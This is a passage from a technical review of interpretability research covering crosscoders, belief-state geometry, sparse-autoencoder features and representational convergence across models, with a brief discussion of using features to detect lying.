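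The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that when a feature spans many layers, several layers may have built it together, or one layer may have created it and later ones amplified it. A crosscoder alone does not show which happened.

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare versions of a model during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that a feature counts as shared if its directions in the two versions have similar lengths. If one length is close to zero, the feature belongs to the other version.

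The length of a feature's direction in each layer can exaggerate how many layers the feature is spread across. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that crosscoder features have directions of roughly similar length in every layer, but in practice depend on only one or two layers on average.

### Belief states and tiling

When a text comes from hidden states that change as a Markov chain, the best summary of the text so far is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given that text. Given the belief state, the past and future text are independent, so it satisfies mediation, but it can't always be determined from the future text alone. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state.

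*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that Shai and colleagues found this geometry in 2024 in small transformers trained only on such sequences. It also distinguishes belief states, where nearby points represent similar probabilities, from arrangements of concepts, such as days on a circle, where nearby points represent similar meanings.

Ordinary language models can also form belief states while reading. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences from hidden Markov models with no explanation. A linear map from the model's vectors fitted the true belief states much better than it fitted random or shuffled ones. For all but one kind of sequence, the vectors also gave more accurate belief states than the true next-token probabilities did, so the vectors contained more than the model's next-token prediction.

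Such geometry is harder to find in ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B by grouping SAE features with similar directions and fitting triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents to each group, which produced 13 candidates. A candidate might be an artefact of tiling, in which separate features happen to cover different parts of a triangle and the position between the corners means nothing.

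Levinson tests whether the position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both. None of three groups of randomly chosen features passed.

Three random groups are too few for a firm conclusion. If random and real groups were equally likely to pass, all five successes would still be real groups 29% of the time. The single-feature baseline is also easy to beat, because specifying a position in a triangle takes two numbers, and any two useful features might do better than one. The best pair of features would be a fairer baseline.

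Levinson also pushed the model's vectors toward particular corners and checked whether its output changed accordingly. Most real groups scored no better than the random ones. The highest score, 0.42 against 0.36 for the best random group, came from a group that seems to track first, second and third person. It was the only candidate to do well on both prediction and intervention, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

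### Comparing whole models

Features from different models have no common set of directions, so researchers usually compare which inputs each model treats as similar. The Platonic representation hypothesis (2024) is that models converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the supporting trend appeared in nearest-neighbor overlap, the share of an input's closest neighbors that two models have in common, but was very weak in centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

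CKA can also be high when two representations are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d components each, CKA is about d/(n + d), or 0.8 for 1,000 inputs and 4,000 components. By contrast, the nearest-neighbor overlap between unrelated models is about 1% with 1,000 inputs and ten neighbors, whatever their width.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for width and for a second bias, which arises because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After these corrections, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about local neighborhoods remained.

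*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of models for agreement in their similarity values, within a set tolerance, as well as in their pattern of neighbors. Global agreement was statistically significant for 196 pairs at a tolerance of 0.001, but for only 123 at 0.0001. The models' representations seem to match more closely in which things are neighbors than in exactly how near those neighbors are.

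### Reading concepts out of a model

Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features would let them check that a model never lies. Failing to find a feature for lying in one SAE would be weak evidence that the model has none, because the SAE may have missed it. A feature that appears in a quarter of runs has a 75% chance of being absent from any one run and a 6% chance of being absent from ten runs in a row.

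Features that reappear across runs are the safest to interpret, because other distances tend to agree about them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features affect the model's predictions most and make up most of the features with a match in the next layer. In a version of GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of its features could still score well, so a convincing description is not enough to make a feature safe to interpret.

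For unstable features and curved concepts, a group of features, or the space it spans, is a better unit of analysis than any single direction. Looking for features that fire on the same tokens helps to find the group, and removing the group from the model shows whether later layers use it. The number of features in the group and the boundaries between them often change from one SAE to another.

A stable direction may still mean different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues found a pair of opposite features that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from a press conference in another. They pushed the model along several such pairs and asked a second model which feature the resulting text matched. The second model was unsure in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.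 A label based on a feature's strongest examples in other texts could therefore be wrong for the text being studied.
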